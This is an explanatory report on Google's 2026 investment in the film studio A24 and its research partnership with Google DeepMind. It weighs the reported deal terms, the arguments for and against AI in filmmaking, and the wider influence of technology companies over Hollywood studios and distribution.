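# Google's investment in A24 and Big Tech's growing role in Hollywood

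## What Google and A24 agreed in June 2026

A24 is an independent American company that produces and distributes films and television series. On 22 June 2026, Google announced that it had invested in A24 and that its AI research lab, Google DeepMind, would work with the studio on new tools for filmmakers. Press reports put the investment at about $75 million. It was Google's first stake in a film studio.

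The largest technology companies, often called Big Tech, already had a firm place in film before Google's deal with A24. Apple and Amazon finance and release their own films, and Amazon bought the studio MGM, with its roughly 4,000 films, for $8.5 billion in 2022, according to Celluloid Junkie's *Latest A24 Investment Round Values the Indie Darling at $3.5 Billion* (2024). Google's investment in A24 is less than 1% of that sum, reportedly gives Google no films, and has research as its declared purpose. People in and around Hollywood have argued since the week of the announcement about whether Google is a friend or a foe, and much of that argument depends on terms that the two companies have not published.

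### The studio and the laboratory

Daniel Katz, David Fenkel and John Hodges founded A24 in 2012. By June 2024, the company had a library of more than 150 films and 50 television series, and had won 16 Oscars, according to TheWrap's *A24 Raises New Funding Led by Josh Kushner’s Thrive Capital*. Its films include *Moonlight*, *Uncut Gems* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and its series include *Euphoria* and *Beef*. A24 is known for letting directors make distinctive films; No Film School's *What You Need to Know About A24's Partnership with Google DeepMind* gives Ari Aster, Robert Eggers and Celine Song as examples. Unusually for a studio, its name also sells tickets. Cabili (2026), in *Google is investing $75 million in A24*, cites a survey in which more than half of moviegoers called themselves A24 fans, though the data came from A24.

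A24 has been expanding beyond arthouse films for some time. In late 2023 it was looking for more commercial projects based on existing properties, TheWrap reported. Its revenue then more than doubled in two years, according to TechRepublic's *AI Goes Hollywood* (2026), while it moved into unscripted television and theatre and opened an office in the United Kingdom. Its most expensive production so far is an adaptation of the video game *Elden Ring*, which Alex Garland is directing on a budget of about $175 million.

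A24's horror film *Backrooms* opened in American cinemas on 29 May 2026, a little over three weeks before the Google announcement. Its director, Kane Parsons, adapted it from his own YouTube series about a seemingly endless maze of corridors. Parsons was 20, and DW called him the youngest filmmaker to top the US box office. The film took $81.5 million in the United States and Canada on its opening weekend, according to the Miami Herald's *A24's ‘Backrooms' earns $100 million, after less than a week in theaters*. A24's previous best opening was $25.5 million, for *Civil War*. Within six days, *Backrooms* had also passed the studio's record for a whole domestic run, the $96 million earned by *Marty Supreme*.

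A24 was not in trouble when it took Google's investment. Its film *Backrooms* has grossed $400.1 million worldwide, including $197.5 million domestically, according to The Numbers' *Backrooms (2026)*. That is forty times its $10 million production budget, though A24 receives only part of the gross because cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales and A24 made the film with several other companies. Articles about the Google deal often give an outdated worldwide gross of $300 million.

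Google DeepMind began in London in 2010 as an independent company called DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its AI research groups in 2023. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, runs it. The Ankler described it as Google's flagship AI lab and named three of its systems: Gemini, the language model in Google's chatbot; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and Veo, a generative video model, which produces moving images from a written description, a picture or existing footage. Veo is the closest of the three to a film studio's business.

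### What Google stated and what the press reported

In a post on 22 June, Google confirmed an investment in A24 without giving the sum and described a research collaboration "spanning multiple projects over time". Nearly everything else reported about the deal comes from journalists, and much of it from a single report in The Wall Street Journal, so articles that repeat the same terms do not each confirm them independently. Cabili, for instance, credits the Journal for the sum.

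Two accounts add their own reporting. In *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership*, Knapp (2026) presented the nature of the investment as the outlet's own finding. In *Google DeepMind signs AI research deal with film studio A24*, the Reuters reporters Rooprai and Chmielewski (2026) cited an unnamed source familiar with the matter. They also asked DeepMind about the $75 million figure, but it did not comment on it.

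| Term | In Google's post | In press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Google confirms one but gives no sum | About $75 million |
| Link to the research | One announcement covers both | Knapp: part of the AI deal, not a capital raise |
| Length | Multiple projects "over time" | Cabili: multi-year |
| Exclusivity | No mention | Cabili: non-exclusive |
| A24's library and data | No mention | Cabili: off-limits to Google |
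| Working method | Researchers work "side-by-side" | Rooprai and Chmielewski: A24 gets access to DeepMind's research and infrastructure |
| Creative control | New technology should serve the filmmakers' vision | Rooprai and Chmielewski: filmmakers keep full control |

In a capital raise, a company sells shares to fund its business, often to several investors at once, and the price they pay sets a value for the whole company. A24 did this in 2022 and 2024. If Knapp is right that Google's investment was not a capital raise, A24 was probably not seeking funds, and the deal may not have set a new valuation. Knapp also describes the money as funding research into filmmaking tools. Neither company has confirmed that A24 must spend it that way, or said whether Google received new shares or bought existing ones.

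The agreement is non-exclusive, so each side can make similar agreements with others. The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24* covers only what this means for A24, which can keep using other companies' tools. It seems equally important that nothing in the reported terms stops DeepMind from working with A24's competitors, or from selling them whatever A24's filmmakers help it build.

A24's defenders rely most on the term about its library, meaning its finished films and series. Cabili reports that the rest of A24's "content data" is off-limits too, and the Reuters source said that the arrangement is not an intellectual property or data-training deal. The Next Web concluded that Google cannot train its models on A24's catalogue. That is a reasonable interpretation of the reported terms, but it is still an interpretation, and the same article wrongly credits A24 with *Obsession*, which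 Focus Features released. The reports cover only what A24 already has, so it is unclear what will happen to the material that filmmakers and researchers produce together while testing tools, such as drafts, sketches, corrections and notes on what went wrong.

Reports differ on who keeps creative control, and over what. An unnamed source told Reuters that filmmakers would retain full creative control. Screen Daily, also relying on unnamed sources, reported that A24 "retains full creative control of its own growth". A contract could protect a director's say over a film without protecting a studio's say over its business, or vice versa. No one has published the contract's wording.

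The accounts also differ, to a lesser extent, on what the partnership covers. Google wrote about helping artists develop "new workflows and techniques", which seems to refer to making films. Knapp and Cabili both report that the partners also plan tools for distribution. Screen Daily likewise reports that they are looking at how stories are developed, produced and distributed.

A24 did not comment when Screen Daily covered the announcement. Its fullest statement came on 26 June, after an angry response from fans. *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash* (Gonzalez, 2026), citing Wired, quotes the A24 spokesperson Sophia Shin as saying, "This is a research partnership." Shin said that A24 wanted to decide what tools get built for artists, and added, "We'd rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines." Her remarks explain why A24 signed but do not settle the open questions about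 price, ownership or data.

### What $75 million buys

No report gives the size of Google's stake, so the best anyone can do is estimate it from A24's last known valuation, the $3.5 billion that investors put on the company in 2024:

$75 million ÷ $3,500 million ≈ 2.1%

If A24 issued new shares and was worth $3.5 billion before Google invested its $75 million, Google's stake is still about 2.1%. The valuation affects the estimate far more, and it is two years old. A24's revenue has more than doubled, so the company is probably worth more now. Google's money would buy 1.5% at a valuation of $5 billion and about 1.1% at $7 billion. For Google to own 5%, A24 would have to be worth only $1.5 billion, down from $2.5 billion in 2022. Unless Google got its shares at a steep discount, it owns a very small part of the studio.

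A small stake does not have to mean a small say, because investors can negotiate rights that go beyond their votes. A24's own history has a good example. Thrive Capital, the New York investment firm that led the 2024 funding round, put in roughly $75 million, about the same as Google. Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, joined A24's board as part of that investment. Public reports do not give Google a board seat, an observer or a veto, and they do not rule these out either. The comparison has limits: Thrive led a funding round, which usually gives an investor some power over the terms, whereas Google's money came attached to a research agreement. (Thrive is also an investor in OpenAI, so a backer of one of DeepMind's main rivals already had a seat on A24's board two years before Google arrived.)

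On paper, A24's founders and employees still control the company. Celluloid Junkie reported in 2024 that outside investors owned only 12.5% of A24, and Google's stake would add about 2%. The 12.5% figure is rough. A24 raised $225 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in 2022 and a rumoured $250 million or so in 2024, though it did not disclose the full size of the 2024 round. Together, those sums imply outside ownership nearer 15%. On either figure, Google and all other outside investors combined would own far less than half of the company.

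Google's $75 million investment in A24 is very small for Alphabet. It equals about 0.04% of the company's planned capital spending for 2026, which The Next Web reported in June as $175 billion to $185 billion, most of it presumably for AI. Google has also committed up to $40 billion to the AI company Anthropic, according to Cabili, more than 500 times what it put into A24.

For A24, the same sum would pay for seven films on the budget of *Backrooms*, or more than two-fifths of *Elden Ring*. That is useful to an independent studio, but hardly enough to make it dependent on Google. If A24 does become dependent, it seems more likely to be on Google's technology, since the Reuters source listed DeepMind's research, infrastructure and "global reach" among the things A24 would gain.

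### A24 Labs and Scott Belsky

A24 Labs, the studio's technology group, is responsible for A24's half of the research. Cabili and TechRepublic both report that the group has 20 people, while Attack of the Fanboy reports about two dozen. Many fans first heard of A24's plans for it through a New Yorker article. According to The Daily Dot's *A24 needs to check themselves before they wreck themselves*, the article described A24 partner Scott Belsky assembling a team of engineers and designers. Google's post does not name the group, but Belsky wrote on social media about "our Labs team" working with DeepMind's.

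A24's three founders are Katz, Fenkel and Hodges. Belsky joined as a partner more than twelve years after them, though some coverage wrongly calls him a co-founder. TBPN Digest's *Scott Belsky leaves Adobe after 7 years to join A24 as partner* (2025) dates the news to 31 January 2025, which fits Cabili's statement that he came from the software company Adobe that year. Belsky started Behance, which Adobe bought in 2012.

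This bears on whose idea the partnership was. Cabili reports that DeepMind and A24 were already talking before Belsky joined, so the talks must have lasted most of a year and a half and begun well before A24 made its fortune from *Backrooms*. The studio was already interested before it hired Belsky from the software business, so he did not bring Google in. A24 may have hired him because of that interest.

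Belsky has nonetheless become the deal's main public advocate on A24's side. He argues that AI developers put filmmakers off by pitching the technology as a way to make films cheaper and faster. He told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks that TechRepublic repeated, that A24 saw better uses for it, which would leave creative control intact and help filmmakers take risks. He added that the coming tools "won't look anything like the prompted generation type of AI" that makes people uncomfortable, meaning systems that turn a typed request into finished footage.

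The tools are still largely undefined, as Belsky acknowledged in his social media post: "These workflows are TBD." The only concrete project named so far is an application that generates storyboards, the drawings that plan a scene before filming. Reports describe it as work under way at A24 Labs but do not establish that DeepMind had any part in it.

### The position in December 2026

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and A24 team up on AI filmmaking research* noted that the partners had no products or results to show when they announced the deal. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a released tool, research paper or finished film that either partner credits to the collaboration, and no newer report of Google's percentage stake or A24's current valuation.

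Five months is short for a multi-year research project, and companies often test tools privately for much longer, so the partners' silence is weak evidence of anything. It is also hard to judge whether the project is late, because neither partner has published a date or a target, and Google wrote in its post that the goals, technical outputs and creative milestones "will evolve over time".

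## Friend, foe or neither: the main views of the deal

The phrase "friend or foe" comes from The Week's *Google*, a July 2026 digest of press opinion that quotes five journalists. Two of them disagree about A24. John Semley, writing in Wired, thinks the deal shows AI companies "deepening their influence in Hollywood", while Brian Welk of IndieWire thinks film lovers have no cause for concern. The digest quotes the other three, Charles Pulliam-Moore of The Verge, Jake Kanter of Deadline and Aaron Pruner of CNET, only on AI in film generally. Pulliam-Moore was not commenting on the deal, since AI Nexus Daily's *The future of Hollywood isn’t feeding prompts into vanilla gen AI models* (2026) carried the opening of his article on 13 June, nine days before Google's announcement.

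So the digest better reflects what film journalists think of AI than what they think of this agreement. It also makes opinion look more evenly divided than it was. nss magazine's *The production company A24 has entered into a partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions only a "few enthusiastic headlines" and says the public reacted mostly with anxiety.

The Week gives each person at most a few lines, so the full arguments have to be pieced together from several people, including the executives behind the deal and filmmakers who have spoken against it or against AI. Most of their comments fit one of three positions.

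### Friend: better to shape the tools than to receive them

A24 and DeepMind both argue that artists gain by taking part while engineers are still developing AI tools. With the unstated steps filled in, their argument goes like this:

1. Technology companies will build AI tools for film whether or not filmmakers take part.
2. Filmmakers who work with the developers early can influence what the tools do. Those who wait can only accept or refuse the finished product.
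3. The agreement gives A24's filmmakers that kind of influence.
4. The price is low, because A24 hands over neither its films nor its data, and its directors can ignore the tools.
5. So filmmakers are better off with the deal than without it.

*Hollywood Needs AI*, a guest column in TheWrap, states the first premise most bluntly. The columnist expects feature films made entirely with generative AI by 2028 at the latest, and warns that if Hollywood does not champion the tools, technology companies "will have the power to control the future of film". Pruner also thinks AI is "obviously here to stay".

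The claim that AI filmmaking tools will arrive with or without a studio's cooperation is hard to dispute for any single studio. Google was developing Veo, its video model, before it invested in A24, and would presumably have continued if A24 had refused. The claim is weaker for the industry as a whole, because a company that wants to sell tools to professional filmmakers needs professionals to test them and studios to buy them. If every studio signs a deal because it expects the others to, that shared expectation helps make the claim true.

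The column also fits A24's case less neatly than it first appears to. Its author treats technology companies as the danger, and A24 responded to that danger by partnering with one of the largest. That could still be the right response, but only if the partnership gives filmmakers some say, which is the third premise.

A24 and Google DeepMind both say artists should be involved in developing AI tools. A24 spokesperson Sophia Shin said artists should have a voice in shaping the tools "rather than having tools handed to them" (Gonzalez). Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, argued in a statement that the best way to build tools that "empower artists" is to work directly with filmmakers from the beginning (mxdwn Movies, *A24 Gives Explanation For Research Partnership With Google's AI Unit*, 2026). Eli Collins, a vice-president at DeepMind, expects breakthroughs when technology reaches "the best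 minds in the field" (Howard, *Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well*, 2026).

The two companies' accounts differ more on how much influence A24 will have. Shin said that A24 wants to "dictate what tools get built for artists". Google wrote in its post that A24 and its filmmakers "can help shape new technology" and that DeepMind will receive their "feedback and guidance". An adviser can have a great deal of influence but does not decide what a company builds, and neither partner has published anything that gives A24 a vote on DeepMind's plans. A24 does have some leverage, because it can stop cooperating and its engineers at A24 Labs can build things that DeepMind will not.

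Welk provides most of the support for the fourth premise. The Week quotes Welk as saying that the arrangement is not an "IP deal nor a data-training deal", and Welk contrasts it with the studio Lionsgate's partnership with the AI video company Runway and with Disney's stake in OpenAI. The wording is close to what an unnamed source told Reuters, so Welk may have been repeating the same briefing rather than confirming it. Welk's point also concerns only what Google does not take, so someone could accept it and still doubt that A24's directors will have much effect on what DeepMind builds.

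According to mxdwn Movies, A24 has not told filmmakers to use the AI tools. Directors who dislike AI can therefore ignore them, but this freedom protects them less than it seems to, because a studio can make a tool optional and still set budgets and schedules as if everyone used it. Nothing suggests that A24 has done this.

*Hollywood's AI Anxiety on Full Display as Google's A24 Investment Draws Fire* (Dotan, 2026) cites people close to A24 who said that filmmakers pushed for the AI tools and that executives did not impose them for business reasons. If that is true, much of the worry about artists being forced to use them goes away. The claim fits reports that A24 and DeepMind were talking long before the deal. But the sources are anonymous, and the studio had every reason to want people to believe the claim during a week of bad publicity.

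A broader version of the friend's case does not involve Google. The producer Cary Woods (2026), in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, asks what AI could put on screen that filmmakers could not before. Woods does not come from effects-heavy filmmaking, having worked on *Kids* and three other films with Harmony Korine. One example Woods gives is Steven Soderbergh's documentary *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, which combines archival material with AI-generated video. Woods accepts that artists have legitimate concerns about ownership, pay and consent, but sees AI as the latest in a series of changes, including sound, digital cameras and computer-generated imagery, none of which removed the need for creative vision.

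That history is more reassuring for directors than for everyone else. Sound films still needed directors, but they put thousands of cinema musicians out of work. The comparison also doesn't apply to ownership, since a studio could buy a digital camera without selling shares to its manufacturer.

### Foe: A24's good name, other people's work and an investor's influence

The critics share a conclusion more than they share an argument. Their main premises are these:

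1. Google wants serious filmmakers to accept its generative models, and A24's reputation will help it win them over.
2. Those models learned from the work of people who never agreed to it.
3. Studios will use tools that save labour to employ fewer people.
4. An investor gains influence over the company that takes its money.
5. So the deal harms the people who make films, even if A24 itself does well out of it.

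The friend's argument needs every one of its steps, but a critic of the deal can drop one or two and keep their conclusion. Erik Barmack drops the third in *A24, Google DeepMind and the Dangerous Business of Selling Cool*, published in The Ankler. He argues that the risks of the partnership fall entirely on one side and are "not about jobs". That side is evidently A24's, since the article opens with the unusual value of the studio's logo, which can interest people in a film before they know what it is.

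Supporters and critics of the deal often agree on roughly what A24 brings to Google, but disagree about whether Google deserves it. No Film School, which also set out the case for exploring AI, wrote that A24 gives Google "unmatched creative legitimacy" with young directors. Séamus Bellamy (2026), in *A24 Films succumbs to the AI darkside*, called A24 a new "foot soldier" in a campaign against the creative class.

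Bellamy objects to the deal despite quoting the report that Google gets no access to A24's library or data. This is consistent, because the second premise concerns material that AI companies used before the deal. Welk's defence does not address that premise, since Google can leave A24's films alone and still bring to the partnership a model trained on other people's films. Even the columnist who wrote that Hollywood needs AI acknowledges the grievance, and credits a filmmakers' campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation" with helping to lead the way on ethical rules.

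On jobs, Pruner writes of "very real concerns" that AI will make many Hollywood careers obsolete, and Semley discusses the A24 deal alongside a protest letter about AI cloning of child actors' voices on *Peppa Pig*. The critics' most useful figure comes from AI enthusiasts within the industry, whose estimate that AI could "fit five movies into what we would typically spend on one" is quoted in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026). On that estimate, a studio would have to make five times as many films just to spend what it spends now. Whether it would do so depends on how many films audiences will pay to see. It is also unclear how much of the money would go to wages. Scott Belsky, the head of A24 Labs, has distanced A24 from the pitch that AI makes films cheaper and faster. But a tool that A24 designs to help directors take risks could still save labour,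 and another studio could buy it for that reason.

Semley's main concern is influence. In a passage quoted by The Week, he counts A24's deal among several "controversial marriages between Silicon Valley and Hollywood", which he thinks have unsettled audiences and film crews. He also reports that fans fear more "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-made material. Google's stake is probably very small, so any influence would have to come from something else, such as undisclosed rights, A24's reliance on DeepMind's technology or the hope of further investment.

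The filmmaker and actress Justine Bateman made the most specific prediction, telling A24's directors within a day of the announcement to "prepare to have your films altered against your wishes", as Howard reported. She cited the version of *The Wizard of Oz* that Google helped to adapt for the Sphere, a Las Vegas venue with a giant wraparound screen. Bateman complained that the adaptation put chief executives' faces into the crowd and removed the director's choices of focus.

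The Sphere version of *The Wizard of Oz* supports a narrower worry than hers, that a film's owner and a technology company can agree between themselves to change it. Google could work on the film because its owner, Warner Bros., agreed. Victor Fleming, the credited director, died in 1949 and could not object. Living directors have contracts, some of which give them the final say over the edit, and the reported terms of the A24 deal keep Google away from the studio's existing films. A worried A24 director should probably look first at their contract with the studio.

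Critics of the deal mention Kane Parsons, who directed *Backrooms*, more than any other filmmaker, but his best-known remarks came before it. By 5 June, more than two weeks before the announcement, mxdwn Movies' *Backrooms Director Kane Parsons Will "Absolutely Not" Be Embracing AI* (2026) had reported on several interviews in which he spoke of AI's "harmful consequences" for Hollywood and society. He told The Australian that if he could make generative AI disappear forever, he probably would, and that using it "defeats the purpose entirely for me". Howard and others later cited these remarks alongside the A24 news, but Parsons was not talking about Google or the partnership. Welch's *‘Backrooms’ Director Kane Parsons Says He’s ‘Anti-AI’* (2026) reports that he was still calling himself "anti-AI" in November.

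Part of Parsons's objection doesn't depend on any of the premises above. He enjoys making images, and a machine that makes them for him takes away his reason for doing the work. No contract term could meet that objection, however well it protected A24's library, but a different kind of tool might. Parsons was speaking of generative AI, and Belsky has promised something unlike prompted generation. Both men could be right, depending on what DeepMind and A24 build.

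Critics can also cite Parsons's career in reply to Woods, who hopes that AI will open doors for filmmakers. Howard quotes a writer who noted that much of the publicity for *Backrooms* celebrated Blender, a free program for making 3D images that anyone can learn. Critics can argue that if a 20-year-old director can reach the top of the box office using Blender, a lack of AI is not what keeps newcomers out. But most people who learn Blender do not make a hit film, so one exceptional director's success is weak evidence about other newcomers.

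### Neither: the argument has come too late

Other commentators think that both sides make too much of the deal. Their reasoning is shorter:

1. Filmmakers already use AI widely, often without telling anyone.
2. One research agreement and a small investment will not change that much.
3. So the anger at A24 is misplaced, and people would do better to learn what the tools do and argue about which uses are acceptable.

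In the technology newsletter Newcomer on 1 July, Tom Dotan called A24's announcement "fairly innocuous" and the film purists' resistance "understandable but misplaced". No Film School's *What A24's New AI Partnership With Google Could Mean for Filmmakers* also plays down the deal, saying it is probably just a partnership between two brands for now.

The first premise comes largely from Kanter's Deadline article *Hollywood Studios Quietly Use AI to Alter Movies in Post-Production*, which compared studios' hidden use of AI to cosmetic surgery. Kanter does not excuse the secrecy. In the passage The Week quotes, producers keep quiet because they are "terrified of audience and industry backlash", and the remedy is to educate audiences about the technology if it really helps people make better films. Some of the secrecy may already be fading. *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), a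 report from the news agency AFP published in The Citizen, describes studios working with AI start-ups and using the technology "more and more openly".

Janice Min, who runs The Ankler, went further, saying "with some certainty" that every best picture nominee of the year had used AI in production. Futurism's *Walk of Shame* repeats the claim but warns that "AI" can refer to many non-generative tools that were in use long before ChatGPT. People easily confuse these tools with generative AI. In the summer, Deadline drew criticism for a headline implying that the director Gregg Araki had used AI in *I Want Your Sex*. According to Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026), the technology was machine-learning audio processing of a kind much older than today's language models.

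This confusion weakens the argument. Perhaps every large film uses AI if the term includes any software that learns from data, but that does not answer Parsons, who objects to generative AI in particular. Widespread use of generative AI would be a good reply to people who think A24 has broken a taboo, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Min's claim, for example, does not distinguish generative AI from other kinds.

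Wide use also doesn't make AI harmless. Critics could say that studios hide AI because they know viewers would object, which is close to what Kanter reports. Semley's complaint, which is about the power of a few technology companies in Hollywood, would stand even if every director used AI happily.

Pruner holds a gentler version of this position. He thinks Hollywood has not yet worked out how it feels about AI, since Steven Spielberg and Quentin Tarantino "look down" on it while Martin Scorsese is embracing it. He advises filmmakers to "get familiar with the tools" and to trust that strong and unusual storytelling can still stand out. His reasoning is close to A24's and relies on the same belief that nobody can stop the technology. But filmmakers can learn the tools without a studio selling a stake to Google.

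Pulliam-Moore argues that AI by itself has so far made nothing "people would pay to see", and finds more promise in artists who bend the technology to their own style. His main example is the animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, which supports Belsky's distinction between prompted footage and better uses of AI. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* explains that the short was a DeepMind project, so it shows what Google's researchers can do with artists on a film of their own. A24 is a separate company with its own films to protect, and may find working with Google harder.

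A dispute in November tested the idea that anger over AI in film is misplaced. *David Fincher's New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after early screenings of Fincher's Netflix film, *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, viewers blamed AI for faces that changed mid-scene and garbled fine lines. Fincher, whom critics have long praised for effects that nobody notices, described himself in an interview as "not a Luddite" and defended AI's place in filmmaking. The dispute supports Dotan in one way, since A24 is plainly not the only target. But it also complicates Dotan's case, because these viewers were objecting to what they saw on the screen, and an established director's defense of the technology did not help.

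### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no discovery about the contract will settle it. Someone who thinks, as Parsons does, that the labour of making images is the point of the work can accept everything A24 has said about the deal and still want no part of it. Most of the other claims depend on matters of fact:

1. **Do technology companies change which films get made when they own or fund studios?** Semley's fear of influence assumes that they do. A24's defenders need it to be untrue, or at least untrue of an investor with so small a stake.
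2. **How different is this deal from other studios' AI agreements?** Welk thinks the difference is large enough to reassure film lovers, while Semley puts the deal in a line with earlier ones.
3. **What does DeepMind get out of it?** Google names feedback from leading artists. Critics, and some supporters, add the use of A24's reputation. The answer matters to anyone trying to judge whether $75 million was a good price for A24.
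4. **Does leaving A24's library out protect artists' work?** It may protect the films that A24 has already made. The critics are asking about the work that taught Google's models in the first place, and new material from the joint research is a further problem.
5. **What do the tools do on an actual film?** Belsky says that they will look nothing like prompted generation. If so, some of the objections to generative AI may not apply to them.
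6. **Will film workers lose jobs, and can union contracts prevent it?** Cheaper production could mean smaller crews or more films. Barmack does not think that jobs are where the danger lies, and Pruner takes the fear seriously.
7. **Do audiences mind, and do studios tell them?** Dotan and Kanter both treat the backlash as something that better understanding could reduce. That is a prediction about how people will react once they know what they are watching, and the complaints about Fincher's film suggest that it could be wrong.

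## Whether technology owners change which films get made

Technology companies have gained power over films by buying studios, financing films and running the services people watch them on. Whether John Semley is right to worry about Google's influence at A24 depends on how these companies have used that power and how much of it an investor with a small stake gets.

### How technology companies entered the film business

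Netflix began renting out DVDs by post in the late 1990s and started streaming in 2007. It depended on the studios, which could raise their prices or keep their films for their own services. So Netflix began funding its own productions, first series such as *House of Cards* in 2013 and then feature films in 2015. By 2025 it was spending about $18 billion a year on films and series. For a long time it kept most of its films out of cinemas or gave them only short runs. But in June 2026 the US Department of Justice noted that Netflix and Apple had both entered cinema release, and cited Netflix's expensive upcoming *Narnia* film as an example.

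Amazon had been making its own series and films for years before it agreed to buy the studio MGM in May 2021. It completed the purchase, for about $8.5 billion, in March 2022. MGM's best-known asset was its share in James Bond, but the producers Barbara Broccoli and Michael G. Wilson, whose family had run the series from the start, kept creative control, including the choice of the next Bond, for nearly three years after the purchase. They passed control to Amazon in February 2025 as part of a new joint venture.

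Apple launched a streaming service in November 2019 and paid for films and series to fill it, without buying a studio. In 2022, *CODA*, which Apple had bought at the Sundance festival, became the first film from a streaming service to win the Oscar for best picture. The Information reported in March 2025 that Apple had been spending more than $5 billion a year on films and series, and that the service was losing more than $1 billion a year. Apple can sustain losses that a company living on film income could not bear for long, so its films depend less on ticket sales and more on the continued interest of Apple's executives.

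Google's power over film comes mainly from YouTube, which it bought in 2006. YouTube tried commissioning its own series, including *Cobra Kai*, but largely stopped in 2022. It has done far better showing what other people make. The audience research company Nielsen found that YouTube accounted for about 13% of the time Americans spent watching television in late 2025, compared with about 8% for Netflix. Those figures exclude viewing on phones and computers.

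In December 2025, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced that YouTube, which Google owns, would have exclusive worldwide rights to the Oscars from 2029 to 2033. The American network ABC keeps the ceremony through 2028, when the hundredth one takes place. YouTube will show it for free, and neither side published the price of the deal. The Academy's members will still choose the winners, but broadcasting fees have long been one of the Academy's largest sources of income, so from 2029 it will depend on Google for much of its money.

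A24, which turned *Backrooms* into a film, has also benefited from YouTube. Kane Parsons found the audience for *Backrooms* there years before Google owned any part of the studio.

### The contest for Warner Bros. Discovery

Netflix came close to owning one of Hollywood's oldest studios. In December 2025, Warner Bros. Discovery agreed to sell Netflix the Warner Bros. studio and the streaming business, which includes HBO Max, for $82.7 billion. Paramount, a rival studio, then bypassed Warner's board and offered shareholders $30 a share, or about $108 billion, for the whole company. Netflix's offer did not include Warner's television networks, such as CNN, so the two prices are not directly comparable.

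Paramount could not have funded that bid itself. David Ellison's company Skydance had bought Paramount only that summer, for $8 billion. The money came largely from his father, Larry Ellison, who founded the software and cloud computing company Oracle. Warner's directors called the funding "illusory" because it came from a family trust that the Ellisons could alter or empty before the sale was complete. Larry Ellison responded on 22 December with what Fortune (2025) described as an irrevocable personal guarantee of $40.4 billion.

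The trust could afford the guarantee. Paramount told shareholders that the trust held 1.16 billion Oracle shares, then worth about $252 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Larry Ellison had pledged about a quarter of those shares against personal debts. The rest would have covered the guarantee more than four times over if Oracle's share price held up.

Paramount later raised its offer to $31 a share, and Netflix withdrew on 26 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Paramount Beats Netflix in Months-Long Fight for Warner Bros* (2026), Paramount's victory required Larry Ellison's personal backing, as well as several bids and meetings with President Trump. The Department of Justice closed its investigation on 12 June without objecting, and the European Commission cleared the merger with conditions on 22 July (Manfredi, 2026, *Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Cleared by European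 Commission With Conditions*). Twelve state attorneys general and the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, fought the merger in court, but the companies completed it on 6 October (Manfredi, 2026, *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*).

ABC News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros* (2026) reports that the final price was $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt, and that the combined company is now called Skydance. David Ellison runs it with co-chief executive Ynon Kreiz.

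The Ellisons, whose fortune comes from Oracle, beat a technology company in the contest for Warner Bros. Oracle did not buy Warner Bros. itself, and the Ellisons are not in the same position as Amazon, whose film studio and cloud business answer to one chief executive. But they have a similar conflict of interest. Oracle sells computing power to AI companies on a huge scale, and OpenAI is among its largest customers, so the family that controls HBO and CNN has a large financial stake in AI's success. Skydance took its present form only in October 2026 and has had little time to show how it will handle this conflict.

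People also disagreed about how the merger would affect the choice of films. Thousands of film and television workers signed an open letter in April warning of "less choice for audiences". According to AFROTECH, plaintiffs suing over the merger argued that the new company would control about 24% of cinema distribution, more than any other distributor, and could release fewer films. Paramount called the suit "without merit". The Department of Justice expected more competition, and pointed out that newer companies were already doing well in cinemas with films such as Amazon's *Project Hail Mary* and A24's *Backrooms*.

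The department may be right about the number of films. But a company could avoid a few films for reasons unrelated to audiences without reducing its total output, and the department's analysis does not cover that case. Someone trying to sell a film that makes powerful people uncomfortable depends on having several separate buyers, and the merger turned two of them into one.

### Amazon and *Artificial*

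*Artificial* is a drama about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose board fired him in November 2023 and took him back within days. Luca Guadagnino directed it, and Andrew Garfield plays Altman. Amazon MGM Studios approved and developed the film, which cost $40 million. In February 2026, Amazon announced a partnership with OpenAI and pledged to invest $50 billion in the company. In June, Amazon dropped the film when it was almost finished.

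According to Screen Daily, Mike Hopkins, who heads both Prime Video and Amazon MGM, reportedly made the decision and told Guadagnino. The newsletter Puck broke the story late on 18 June, after the search for a buyer had begun. *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Drew Mixed Reactions Following Secret Buyer Screenings* (Ruimy, 2026) dates the first secret screenings to 17 and 18 June.

Amazon confirmed the decision on 19 June. Its spokesperson praised Guadagnino and said that the company hoped to work with him again and that the film would be "better served if it were released by a different studio". The spokesperson did not explain why in the statement. TheWrap reported a few days later that the studio denied the film's subject or tone had anything to do with the decision.

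Critics thought Amazon's reason for dropping *Artificial* was obvious. In *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, Cheng and Loving (2026) called the decision the "starkest example of Big Tech siding with business interests over creative freedom" and noted that the OpenAI deal had only just closed. Amazon's pledge to OpenAI was 1,250 times the film's budget, so even a slight risk of damaging the relationship could have outweighed anything the film might earn.

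That gives Amazon a motive, but the main press accounts describe no request from OpenAI and no instruction to Hopkins from elsewhere in Amazon. They offer two other explanations, both from unnamed sources:

- A source familiar with Amazon's thinking told Puck that the finished film was much darker than Simon Rich's original script, and Hopkins withdrew it after seeing a completed cut, according to World of Reel.
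- Sources told Page Six that there was no "grand conspiracy" and that some people at Amazon simply did not like the film. Ruimy, who relays this, adds that buyers' reactions were mixed. One executive's staff were so unimpressed that the company never considered an offer, while another person called the film "excellent".

These accounts do not fit together well. Amazon's studio denied that tone mattered, while the source close to its thinking apparently raised tone unprompted. Neither explanation rules out the investment as a factor. If Hopkins did dislike a darker film, one reason could be that the man it portrayed harshly ran a company in which Amazon was investing $50 billion. A studio head might have released the same cut a year earlier without much thought.

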